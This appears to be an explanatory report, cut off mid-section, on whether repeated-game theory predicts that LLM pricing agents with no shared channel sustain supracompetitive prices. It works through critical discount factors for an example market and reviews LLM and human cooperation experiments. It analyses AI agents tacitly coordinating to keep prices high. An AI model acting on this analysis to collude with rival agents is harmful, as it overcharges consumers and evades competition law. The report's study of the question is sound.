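# Does the folk theorem predict that independently trained LLM pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level, and which monitoring conditions prevent it?

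## The question and the example market

Shops, airlines and online sellers that offer similar products compete on price with the same rivals day after day. Each seller can win customers from its rivals by cutting its price, so they all end up charging less than they would like. An agreement to keep prices up would help them, but competition law forbids it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to plan such an agreement, then drop the plan because it is illegal.

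The merchants may not need to meet, though. If each expects the other to answer a price cut with cuts of its own, both may keep their prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. The folk theorem, a family of results about games that the same players repeat, gives conditions under which keeping prices high is stable. Roughly, the merchants must care enough about future profit, and each must be able to notice when the other cuts its price.

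Software now does much of this price setting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a count showing that more than a third of the vendors of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing by 2015. The newest tools use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. On a much smaller scale, Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a real shop for Project Vend. Some products keep a person involved. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe ready-made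 designs for merchant agents that prepare price changes for an operator to approve.

Suppose two competing sellers each use an LLM to set prices, and the LLMs run on separate systems that exchange no messages. Does the folk theorem predict that prices will stay above the competitive level? What information would have to be hidden from the LLMs for that prediction to fail?

### One round of price setting

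The theory starts from a single round, called the stage game. Two sellers set their prices at the same time, customers decide where to buy, and each seller collects its profit. In the repeated game, the sellers play this round over and over, and each can base its price on what happened in earlier rounds.

At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price while the other kept its price the same. This is also called the static Nash price, because such a pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, as if one owner ran both firms. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever the cause, including a cartel, a pricing error or a lucky guess.

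The competitive price here is above cost because the products differ a little, so some customers stay with the more expensive seller. If the products were identical and every customer went to the cheaper seller, undercutting would push the price down to cost. Bichler and colleagues study that market as well.

### The example market

Calvano and colleagues supplied the market that serves as the running example. It has two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, and the share of potential customers who buy from seller i is

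q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / ( Σ_j exp((2 − p_j)/0.25) + 1 )

where the sum runs over both sellers. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 sets how different the two products are in customers' eyes, and a smaller number would make them closer substitutes. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. A seller's profit per potential customer is (p_i − 1) × q_i.

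The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92 (1.473 and 1.925 to three places). Both come from the same trade-off. A slightly higher price earns more on each sale and loses some buyers. For a seller that looks only at its own profit, gain and loss balance where

p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q),

which rearranges the condition in Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. At 1.473 each seller serves 47% of customers, and 0.25/(1 − 0.471) gives back the margin of 0.473. For the two sellers taken together the condition becomes p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 2q), because a buyer who merely switches from one to the other is no loss to the pair. Only the customers who give up and buy nothing count against a joint price rise, and so the price can go much higher before it stops paying.

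The profits below follow from the formula, with unrounded prices.

| Prices | Who buys | Profit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.47 | 47% from each seller, 6% buy nothing | 0.223 each |
| Both at 1.92 | 36% from each seller, 27% buy nothing | 0.337 each |
| One at 1.66, the other at 1.92 | 62% from the cheaper, 22% from the dearer, 16% buy nothing | 0.412 for the cheaper, 0.201 for the dearer |

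The last row shows why high prices are hard to sustain. When the rival charges 1.92, the most profitable reply in a single round is to charge about 1.66, which raises profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and leaves the rival worse off than under full competition. A price of 1.92 would therefore not hold in a market with only one round. If it lasts over many rounds, either undercutting reduces a seller's later profits enough to offset the 0.075 gain, or the sellers are missing an opportunity.

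Much of the experimental literature uses this market, and Nisan and Zerah describe its demand formula as the field's standard benchmark. Calvano and colleagues ran it with Q-learning, a trial-and-error rule that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation. Fish and colleagues then used LLMs as the sellers. Results from this market can be compared across studies once differences in units are accounted for. Fish and colleagues count 100 potential customers and in some runs multiply all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the models react to the size of the numbers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, has four sellers instead of two, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05, so the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 is supracompetitive in Lee's market.

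Experimenters often summarize an outcome with a profit index, which is 0 when average profit equals the competitive 0.223 and 1 when it equals the monopoly 0.337. Lee points out that the index can turn negative either because prices are too low or because they are far too high. If both sellers in the example market charged 2.50, they would lose so many customers that each would earn only 0.160, for an index of about −0.55. Someone looking only at the index would infer fierce competition, even though buyers would be paying well above the monopoly price.

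The market is also very simple. Demand never shifts, costs are equal and public, and both sellers set their prices at the same time. These simplifications are worth making because they allow exact benchmarks, but in a real market, people would have to estimate the competitive price before they could say that prices are high.

### One period in the life of an LLM pricing agent

An LLM pricing agent is an ordinary program wrapped around a language model. Each period the program assembles a text (the prompt), sends it to the model, reads a number out of the reply and posts that number as the price. In the version of Fish and colleagues, which later studies have copied or trimmed, the prompt has these parts:

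- an instruction in lay terms, whose top priority is to "maximize the user's profit in the long run";
- the unit cost, and a ceiling that no customer would exceed, which discourages absurd prices;
- a record of up to 100 past periods, with the agent's own price, sales and profit and the rival's price;
- two short files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the previous period.

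The model replies with its observations, a new version of both files and a price. The two prices then determine sales, the program adds a line to the record, and the next period begins. One line in a sample prompt shows both sellers at 1.80, with 40.83 units sold and a profit of 32.66. These figures match what the demand formula gives for 100 potential customers.

The prompt deliberately leaves out the demand formula, so the agent has to infer from the record how customers respond. It also leaves out the fact that the rival is a computer and any advice to punish a rival's price cuts or avoid price wars.

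A Q-learning program learns by revising its table after every period. The language model inside a pricing agent stays the same throughout and retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything the agent has learned about its rival must be in the price record or the notes. The agent can respond tomorrow to a price cut today only if tomorrow's prompt includes that cut.

Designers can change each of these parts. Lee shows the model 20 periods and limits each note to 40 words. Bichler and colleagues also run agents that see a summary instead of the raw record. About every 25 periods, these agents choose a set of probabilities, from which the program draws prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the time horizon written into the prompts and gives some agents more of the rival's price history than others. We can therefore infer little from a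 model's name about what a pricing agent can see or how far ahead it is instructed to look, and the folk theorem's conditions concern those two things.

### What "independently trained" and "no shared channel" leave open

In the weakest sense of "independently trained", two shops rent the same model from the same vendor and run it on separate systems. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which agents share an underlying model but not context or memory, as common in multi-agent systems. The agents operate independently, but the same training run produced both, so they share any tendency towards high or low prices that it created.

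The shops may instead rent models from different vendors. In Lee's example, a hardware store's assistant runs on a Google model, and the assistant of a competitor across the street runs on an OpenAI model. Although different companies trained these models, they may not be fully independent, because their training texts overlap. Keppo and colleagues note that these texts include textbook treatments of competition and oligopoly, so both models could have learned the same lesson about price wars.

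A stricter sense of "apart" applies when the agents have learned pricing itself by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn more. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, train small language models this way, some against copies of themselves and some against scripted rivals. Whether such agents trained apart depends on which rivals they trained against. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, distinguish pairs of pricing rules that learned together from rules that learned in separate runs and first meet in the market. A rule from a separate run has adapted to a different rival from the one it now faces.

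Keppo and colleagues stress that firms also write their own instructions, hold different data and update at different intervals. Even two copies of one model may therefore behave quite differently.

"No shared channel" means that the agents cannot exchange messages, share a memory, or use a vendor that pools its clients' private data. They can still see each other's prices, because the prices sellers post for customers are also visible to rivals. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's data interface lets a seller retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. A visible price can also carry information. An agent that raises its price to 1.92 for a few periods, then lowers it when the rival does not follow, has in effect made an offer and withdrawn it. Fish and colleagues say that their agents cannot communicate except through the prices they set.

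In this theory, monitoring means what a seller can observe of its rivals' past prices, not human oversight of an AI system. The folk theorem relies on monitoring and does not need messages between sellers, so banning messages does not remove its main requirement.

Less obviously, if a vendor trained its next model on the queries that pricing agents send, one seller's notes on strategy might shape the model that a competitor rents. Fish and colleagues report that their agents' queries were not used for training, but they leave open whether the concern is justified elsewhere.

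### Three claims that often run together

Somebody who warns that LLM pricing agents will collude may have any of these in mind:

1. High prices can be an equilibrium. There is some pair of strategies that keeps prices above 1.47 and from which neither seller would gain by departing.
2. Agents will reach high prices. The programs that firms actually deploy, starting from an empty record, end up there.
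3. Punishment holds the high prices up. A seller that cut its price would meet cuts in return, and these would cost it more than the original cut had earned.

The folk theorem applies to the claim about equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory". It describes which outcomes sellers could sustain, but predicting which one a given pair of programs will reach requires running them.

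Running the agents does not show whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Suppose prices in the example market hold steady at 1.80. Each agent might be set to answer a price cut by dropping to 1.47 for a long time, or each might have settled on 1.80 and keep charging it whatever its rival did. The price records would be identical in both cases. In the second case, however, a seller could cut its price to about 1.61 and raise its profit from 0.327 to 0.364 every period without any response from its rival, so prices are high because neither agent has found this better reply.

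Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion, and that firms would probably soon discard algorithms that optimise badly. Tran and Yu define collusion by enforcement and argue that an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy than prices that stay high because agents misread their market. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes without human design. Keppo and colleagues defend measuring outcomes on the ground that high prices harm consumers whatever causes them. That seems right about today's overcharge, but it is not enough to decide whether the folk theorem applies. In the theorem, prices stay high because of the response that a cut would provoke, so high prices in a market without that response need another explanation. This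 report therefore uses "tacit collusion" for high prices backed by punishment and "supracompetitive" for other prices above the competitive level.

The first claim, that high prices can be an equilibrium, depends on patience and monitoring, and can largely be checked by calculation for the example market. The second, that agents reach such an equilibrium, has to be tested by experiment. The third, that agents punish price cuts, is the hardest to observe. If no agent cuts its price, the data contain no responses to a cut, so an experimenter has to force a cut to see how the others respond.

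## What the folk theorem says and what it leaves open

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew in the 1950s that repetition can sustain cooperation, but nobody had published the result. Each theorem in the family shows that, if the sellers are patient enough, they can earn any average profits within a wide range in some equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorems differ in how wide the range is and in how believable the punishments that sustain the equilibrium are.

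A seller with discount factor δ values profits π₁, π₂, π₃, … at π₁ + δπ₂ + δ²π₃ + ⋯. Multiplying this sum by (1 − δ) gives an average per round, so a seller that earns 0.337 in every round has an average profit of 0.337 whatever its δ.

### Feasible, minmax and subgame perfect

A pair of average profits is feasible if the sellers can reach it with some combination of prices, or by alternating between combinations. In the example market, a profit of 0.337 each is feasible, but 0.400 each is not, because the two sellers can't earn more than about 0.675 together at any combination of prices.

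A seller's minmax is the lowest profit a rival can force on it when the seller replies as well as it can. If neither seller may price below its cost of 1, the rival does the most harm by charging exactly 1. The seller's best reply is then to charge about 1.32, so each seller's minmax is a profit of 0.069, less than a third of the competitive profit of 0.223. If the rival could charge 0, the minmax would drop to about 0.002. No equilibrium can leave a seller with less than its minmax, since the seller could always switch to its best reply.

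An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the sellers' strategies are best responses to each other from every point in the game onwards, including points reached only if a seller deviates from its strategy.

The oldest folk theorem lacks that last requirement. Suppose each seller charges 1.92 and plans to charge 1 forever if the other cuts its price. The threat would deter both from cutting. But a seller that carried it out would earn nothing from then on, so after a cut it would prefer almost any other response. Its rival therefore has little reason to believe the threat.

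### Friedman's version

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a punishment that the punisher has no incentive to abandon. If sellers are patient enough, they can sustain, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any feasible average profits that give each of them more than a static Nash equilibrium does. The proof for the monopoly price in the example market is as follows.

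1. Both sellers play grim trigger. They charge 1.92 until somebody departs from it, and then both charge 1.47 for ever.
2. After a departure, each seller expects the other to charge 1.47 whatever happens. The best reply to 1.47 is 1.47, and no other price brings a later reward. Neither seller wants to abandon the punishment.
3. Before any departure, the best cut is to 1.66. It earns 0.412 instead of 0.337, a gain of 0.075, and it happens once. In every later round the seller earns 0.223 instead of 0.337, a loss of 0.114. Discounted, those losses add up to 0.114 × δ/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Above some value of δ, the critical discount factor, the cut does not pay.

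The introduction to *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames* rejects the usual notion of a threat for games of this kind and replaces it with "temptation". The term suits sellers that exchange no messages, because neither has to announce anything. Each only has to expect to lose more from a price cut than it would gain.

### Fudenberg and Maskin's version

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, lowered the bar from the static Nash profit to the minmax. With two players, patient enough sellers can sustain any feasible profits above the minmax in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The punishment is harsher than Friedman's, but it ends:

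1. Both sellers charge the target price as long as both did so in the previous round.
2. After any departure, both hold each other to the minmax for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the target price.
3. If anyone departs from the punishment, the count starts again.

In the example market, sellers who hold each other to the minmax both charge 1 and earn nothing. One round of this costs a seller 0.337, more than four times the 0.075 it gained by cutting its price, so one round is enough to deter a cut unless the seller discounts the next round very heavily. A seller that refused to take part in the punishment could earn at most 0.069 in that round, but the punishment would then start again and delay the return to 0.337 by a round. Sellers do better by going along with the punishment, which makes it believable even though it hurts them both.

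The result can fail with three or more players. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which all three players always receive the same payoff. The minmax is 0, yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are. Punishing one player punishes everyone equally, so the punishers cannot be compensated. The theorem therefore adds the condition that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax has as many dimensions as there are players. Players can then reward each punisher slightly afterwards without also rewarding the player it punished. Pricing markets with differentiated products normally meet this condition, because a change in one seller's price changes the sellers' profits by different amounts.

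### What the hypotheses mean for an LLM agent

Both versions assume five things, and each of them translates into some feature of a pricing agent.

The folk theorem assumes that the players know of no last round. The game may go on forever or stop at random, in which case the discount factor δ includes the chance of another round. For an LLM agent, whether this condition holds depends on what the prompt reveals about the end. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), each game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt tells the model only that another round is likely. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) first scored models against the prediction for a known last round, then withdrew the comparison because the prompts had never mentioned that the game would stop after 15 rounds. Cooperation had stayed between 89% and 95%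 throughout, which can be equilibrium behaviour when the players do not know when the game will end.

The folk theorem requires sufficiently patient players, but a language model has no discount factor (δ) to measure its patience. Bichler and colleagues point out that its objective is written in a prompt, whereas a conventional learning program's objective is a formula. An instruction to maximise profit "in the long run" does not specify a value for δ. To apply the theorem, an analyst has to infer δ from the agent's behaviour, or write a time horizon into the prompt and check that prices respond to it.

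The theorem assumes observed actions, meaning that each seller sees all of its rival's past prices without error or delay. For an LLM agent, this means that the rival's true prices appear in the prompt. Different theorems cover markets with late, noisy or private information.

Random pricing is a more pressing complication with LLMs, because the same prompt may produce 1.90 on one call and 1.80 on the next, and the rival sees only the resulting price. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that their result survives when players randomise on purpose and others see only the outcome. They adjust later rewards so that a punisher is equally well off whichever price it draws. An accidental 1.80 from an agent that was supposed to charge 1.92 is a different problem, because grim trigger would answer it with competitive prices for ever.

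*Strategies that depend on history.* A seller must be able to set its price in response to past prices, but a record of one round can be enough. In the form of grim trigger that Keppo and colleagues use, a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged it in the previous round, and the competitive price otherwise. A punishment that lasts a fixed number of rounds needs a record at least that long, or a note that counts the rounds.

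*Mutual best responses after every history.* This is the most demanding condition. Each strategy must be a best response to the other even in situations that may never arise, such as the fourth round after a price cut. The standard theory assumes that the sellers know the demand formula and each other's strategies, but the prompts described earlier give the agents neither. Two agents that hold 1.80 out of habit don't meet the condition. An agent can meet it without doing any game theory, though, as long as no other strategy would earn it more against the rival it faces.

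### When the sellers know the end date

Suppose both sellers know that the market will close after round 100. In round 100, neither can be punished later for cutting its price, so both charge the competitive price of 1.47. Their prices in round 99 cannot change what happens in round 100, so they charge 1.47 in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 1.47 in every round.

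The argument is fragile in theory because it needs a stage game with a single equilibrium, as the example market has. *Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives a two-round game with a good equilibrium worth 4 to each player and a bad one worth 1. Players can earn 5 each in the first round, although a player who deviated would get 6. They in effect agree to play the good equilibrium in the second round if both behave in the first, and the bad one otherwise. This works whenever δ is at least 1/3.

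Backward induction also works only if each seller is certain that the other reasons this way. Fudenberg and Maskin consider players who each see a small probability that the other is a stubborn type, who cooperates until someone deviates and then plays the static Nash equilibrium forever. Cooperating early on may then bring a large payoff, and a player who is wrong about the other loses at most about one bad round's worth. Applied to the example market without discounting, their bound implies that if each seller gives the stubborn type a 5% chance, neither gains by cutting its price while at least 67 rounds remain. With a 1% chance, the figure is about 340. This number does not depend on the total length of the game, so prices can be high for nearly all of a long enough game.

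A seller that has to guess how a language model was set up could easily have doubts of that size. In experiments, LLMs do not behave as backward induction predicts. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Cooperating corresponds to keeping the high price, and defecting to undercutting.

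*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games and told them how many rounds there would be. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, when nobody could punish it any more, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten, so it responded to the known endpoint only in the final round. GPT-5 Nano defected nearly always from the start, as theory predicts, but a model that treated every round as a separate game would behave the same way.

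Smaller models respond more crudely to whether a game has a fixed end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens to a common pot when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But in the game with a fixed end, the model still contributed its usual amount in the last round at all but one of the randomness settings.

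People learn to defect near the end of a repeated game, but slowly. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had subjects play a series of up to 30 games, each with a known number of rounds. In eight-round games with payoffs that favoured cooperation, cooperation began to collapse after about six rounds in the early games and after four or five in the later ones, while first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. A known end date therefore removes the theoretical support for high prices in the example market, but it is weak evidence that actual agents will charge low ones.

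### Many equilibria and no rule for choosing

When the game has no known last round and the sellers are patient, high prices are an equilibrium, but so is charging the competitive price of 1.47 in every round regardless of what has happened. The theory therefore doesn't predict which will occur. Friedman's proof depends on the competitive equilibrium, because it uses competitive pricing forever as the punishment for deviating from the high price.

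These two are part of a continuum. If both sellers charge the same price, they earn more than the competitive profit at any price between 1.47 and about 2.35, and sufficiently patient sellers can sustain any of these prices by Friedman's argument. With Fudenberg and Maskin's harsher punishment and a price floor at cost, the range widens to between about 1.14 and about 2.80. It then includes prices below the competitive level, as well as 2.50, a price at which both sellers earn less than they would under competition. Patient sellers can also sustain outcomes with unequal prices or price cycles.

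Ray makes the same point for sellers of identical products. They need the same patience to sustain any price above cost, up to the monopoly price, so sellers patient enough to keep prices a penny above cost can also sustain the monopoly price. They can sustain prices above the monopoly level too, but this takes more patience. Ray warns that we have no "right" to assume the best collusive equilibrium will occur, because choosing among the equilibria requires considerations from outside the theorem.

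Economists have often made that assumption anyway. A standard shortcut in the study of oligopoly, described in Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook, is to suppose that firms coordinate on an equilibrium that no other equilibrium would improve on for all of them. This doesn't explain how two LLM agents with no shared channel would coordinate. Each would have to expect the other to aim for 1.92 and to react to price cuts in a particular way, and the theorem includes no process for forming those expectations.

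### What people do when cooperation is an equilibrium

Laboratory experiments with people give some idea of how reliable the shortcut is. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data of 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. All the subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of which ended after a random number of rounds, and saw each other's past moves without error. They played several of these games against changing partners, so they had time to learn.

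The experiments differ in δ, here the chance of another round, and in two payoff parameters, g and ℓ. If mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0, then g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating against a defector. Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends only on δ and g, but ℓ also matters to a player who worries that the other may not cooperate.

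Dal Bó and Fréchette capture this worry with risk dominance. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice for a player who considers only grim trigger and permanent defection and believes the other player is equally likely to use either. This test is stricter than requiring only that cooperation be an equilibrium. The table gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the opening round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

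| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Even experienced people cooperated only about half the time when cooperation was an equilibrium. When it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, they behaved much as people do in a single-round game. Risk dominance predicts cooperation better than equilibrium alone, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Two sets of experiments had the same 87.5% chance of another round, and cooperation was risk dominant in both. In the opening round of the seventh game, 86% of subjects cooperated where g and ℓ were both 1/3, but no more than 35% did where g was 1/2 and ℓ was 3.5.

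A finer measure is how confident a player must be that the other is using grim trigger before cooperation becomes worthwhile. Cooperation was high only where a little confidence was enough. Embrey and colleagues tested this measure in games with a known end by comparing a four-round game with an eight-round game. The eight-round game had harsher payoffs, chosen so that both games required the same confidence. First-round cooperation was about the same in both.

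The same calculation applies to the example market if the sellers may charge only 1.92 or 1.47. Then g is about 0.27 and ℓ is about 0.92, since a seller left alone at 1.92 earns only 0.118. At a δ of 0.9, a seller should try the high price if it thinks there is more than a 9% chance that its rival is playing grim trigger. At a δ of 0.5, that chance must be above 56%. High prices are an equilibrium of this two-price market at either δ, but a cautious seller would stay at 1.47 when δ is 0.5.

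Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had opened by cooperating, so two groups facing identical payoffs could end up cooperating at different rates. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still say it is unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games. None of the subjects was a language model, and LLMs may bring quite different expectations to a market. But the experiments do show that cooperation among people can be possible in equilibrium without being likely, even with better monitoring than most real markets offer.

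### Ruling collusion out and comparing markets

A defender of the theorem can still argue that it helps identify when tacit collusion should not last, which is when no equilibrium supports high prices because the sellers are too impatient or cannot see price cuts. Laboratory evidence supports this use. In their own experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation declined to low levels with experience where it could not be an equilibrium. They concluded that cooperation must be a possible equilibrium to arise with experience. The pooled data show the same pattern, with 14% cooperating by the seventh game where cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

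This reasoning is incomplete for LLM agents because it rules out only high prices that depend on punishment. An agent can also keep prices above the competitive level by failing to undercut when undercutting would be more profitable, much as Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round. People in the experiments learned to stop cooperating when it did not benefit them, but a pricing agent may not.

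The theorem can also help to compare markets. Keppo and colleagues build a simple model with grim trigger, derive which changes should make high prices harder to sustain, and then test whether each change moves LLM agents' prices in the predicted direction. Two agents with long horizons in their prompts settled about 22% above the competitive price, a mixed pair about 10% above it, and two with short horizons roughly at it, which is the order the theory implies.

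The ordering from such a model is more reliable than its exact thresholds. The model lets a seller choose only the collusive price or the competitive price, so a seller that undercuts must drop to the competitive price. In the example market, a cut from 1.92 to 1.47 would earn 0.368, while the best cut, to 1.66, earns 0.412. Leaving out the better cut makes collusion look easier to sustain than it is. The experiment also doesn't establish the cause, as Keppo and colleagues acknowledge. A prompt that tells an agent to consider only the current period may lower its prices because the agent no longer takes retaliation into account, or because the wording itself makes it price more aggressively.

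## Calculating how patient the agents must be

Grim trigger gives the simplest test of whether sellers are patient enough. A seller that keeps the high price earns the collusive profit π_C in every round, worth π_C/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts its price earns the deviation profit π_D once and the competitive profit π_N in every later round, worth π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

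δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. For the monopoly price in the example market, it is (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or 0.39 with unrounded profits. A seller that values profit in the next round at only 40% of the same profit in this round would still prefer charging 1.92 to undercutting.

The threshold depends heavily on the price that the sellers are trying to keep.

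| Price both sellers keep | Profit each | Best cut | Profit from the cut | Critical δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.272 | 1.53 | 0.278 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 1.57 | 0.321 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 1.61 | 0.364 | 0.26 |
| 1.92 | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.39 |
| 2.00 | 0.333 | 1.69 | 0.437 | 0.48 |
| 2.31 | 0.240 | 1.76 | 0.509 | 0.94 |

Sellers need almost no patience to sustain prices slightly above 1.47, because a cut from there gains very little. The threshold reaches 1 at about 2.35, where sellers earn no more than under competition and so lose nothing in a price war. With identical products, the threshold is the same for every price up to the monopoly price. For two sellers it is 1/2, because undercutting by a penny doubles a seller's profit for one round and leaves it with none afterwards.

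The two-price model of Keppo and colleagues leaves out the most profitable price cut, so it would put the patience threshold for sustaining the monopoly price at 0.21 instead of 0.39.

The critical δ rises with the number of sellers, because each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and a price cut draws customers from more rivals. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) gives a competitive price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00 for three sellers in this market, and Lee gives 1.33 and 2.05 for four. The calculated critical δ for the monopoly price is 0.49 with three sellers, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five.

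### Milder and harsher punishments

Under grim trigger the punishment is permanent, but real price wars usually end. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), a punishment that lasts a fixed number of rounds deters a price cut only if the gain from the cut does not exceed the discounted profit the seller loses during those rounds. If the sellers in the example market answer a cut with one round at 1.47 and then return to 1.92, they need a δ of at least 0.65. Two rounds lower this to 0.45 and three to 0.41, so a fairly short price war deters cuts almost as well as a permanent one.

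Harsher punishments can lower the threshold for δ below grim trigger's 0.39. The economist Dilip Abreu worked out the most effective ones in 1988 and called them optimal penal codes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes them as punishments that restart after any deviation, as Fudenberg and Maskin's does. In the example market, one round in which both sellers price at 1 deters a price cut from 1.92 if δ is at least 0.22, because the gain of 0.075 is 22% of the 0.337 lost in the next round. Sellers will go along with the punishment if δ is at least 0.20, because deviating from it gains 0.069 and restarts it, which again loses them 0.337 in the next round.

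If prices cannot go below cost, no other punishment can noticeably lower the required δ. No punishment can push a seller's payoff below its minmax of 0.069, and even one that held it there forever would require a δ of about 0.22.

The threshold for the monopoly price therefore runs from 0.22 to 0.65, depending on how the sellers respond to a price cut. An analyst who does not know how two LLM agents would respond cannot pick a single number from that range.

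### From rounds to years

These thresholds apply to δ over one round, which may last a day or an hour in automated pricing. At an interest rate of 10% a year, profit a year from now is worth about 91% of the same profit today. A seller that reprices daily then has a δ of 0.9997, and one that reprices hourly has a δ of 0.99999. δ would fall to 0.39 only if the seller kept each price for nearly ten years.

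A seller may also discount the future because the rivalry might end. If two products stay on sale for a month on average and could disappear on any day, the chance that they will still be on sale the next day is about 97%. The discount factor of a seller that reprices daily would fall below 0.39 only if the chance of the market closing by tomorrow exceeded 60%. Few firms that set prices by software face so high a chance, so impatience will rarely rule out high prices unless rivals take a very long time to notice a price cut.

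Experimenters usually set the discount factor δ at 0.95 per round. If a round is a day, the agent values profit two weeks away at about half as much as profit today, and profit a year away at less than a hundred-millionth as much. No ordinary firm is that impatient, yet 0.95 is still far above the threshold needed to sustain the monopoly price.

### Whether an LLM has a discount factor

The interest rate gives the firm's δ, but a language model sets the prices, and its δ may differ. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested how models discount future money by having them choose between $1,000 immediately and various sums after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, meaning it discounted steeply over the first months and less steeply after that. The folk theorem's constant δ implies an exponential curve, with the same proportional discount for every month.

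GPT-4o at least gave consistent answers. The researchers excluded models whose choices did not form a consistent curve from their main analysis, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that such inconsistency is common. Most of the models it covers, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew and the delay shrank. It would be hard to assign any δ to such a model. To allow for this, *EconEvals* (2025) measures patience and also checks whether the model's choices are consistent and whether it can apply an interest rate given in the prompt.

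Even a consistent answer about $1,000 may be a poor guide to how the model would price widgets after seeing a hundred rounds of sales data. The alternative is to state the horizon in the prompt and test whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, telling the models the chance that the match would end after each round. Mutual cooperation paid 3, defecting against a cooperator paid 5 and mutual defection paid 1, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

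| Chance of ending each round | Implied δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed on the side of the threshold where theory predicts it should. GPT-4o-mini had the same information but cooperated most when it had the least reason to. The percentages partly reflect the opponents, since each tournament ran only once and mixed the LLMs with ten scripted strategies whose numbers changed as the weaker ones were eliminated. But the gap between 2% and 96% is too large for the opponents alone to explain.

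*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports a similar spread across models in a donation game, where agents decide whether to help others and pass on gossip about who did. Cooperation rose with the stated discount factor for most models, and most clearly for reasoning models. Whether agents treat a stated δ as their discount factor therefore seems to depend on the model.

### Horizons written into pricing prompts

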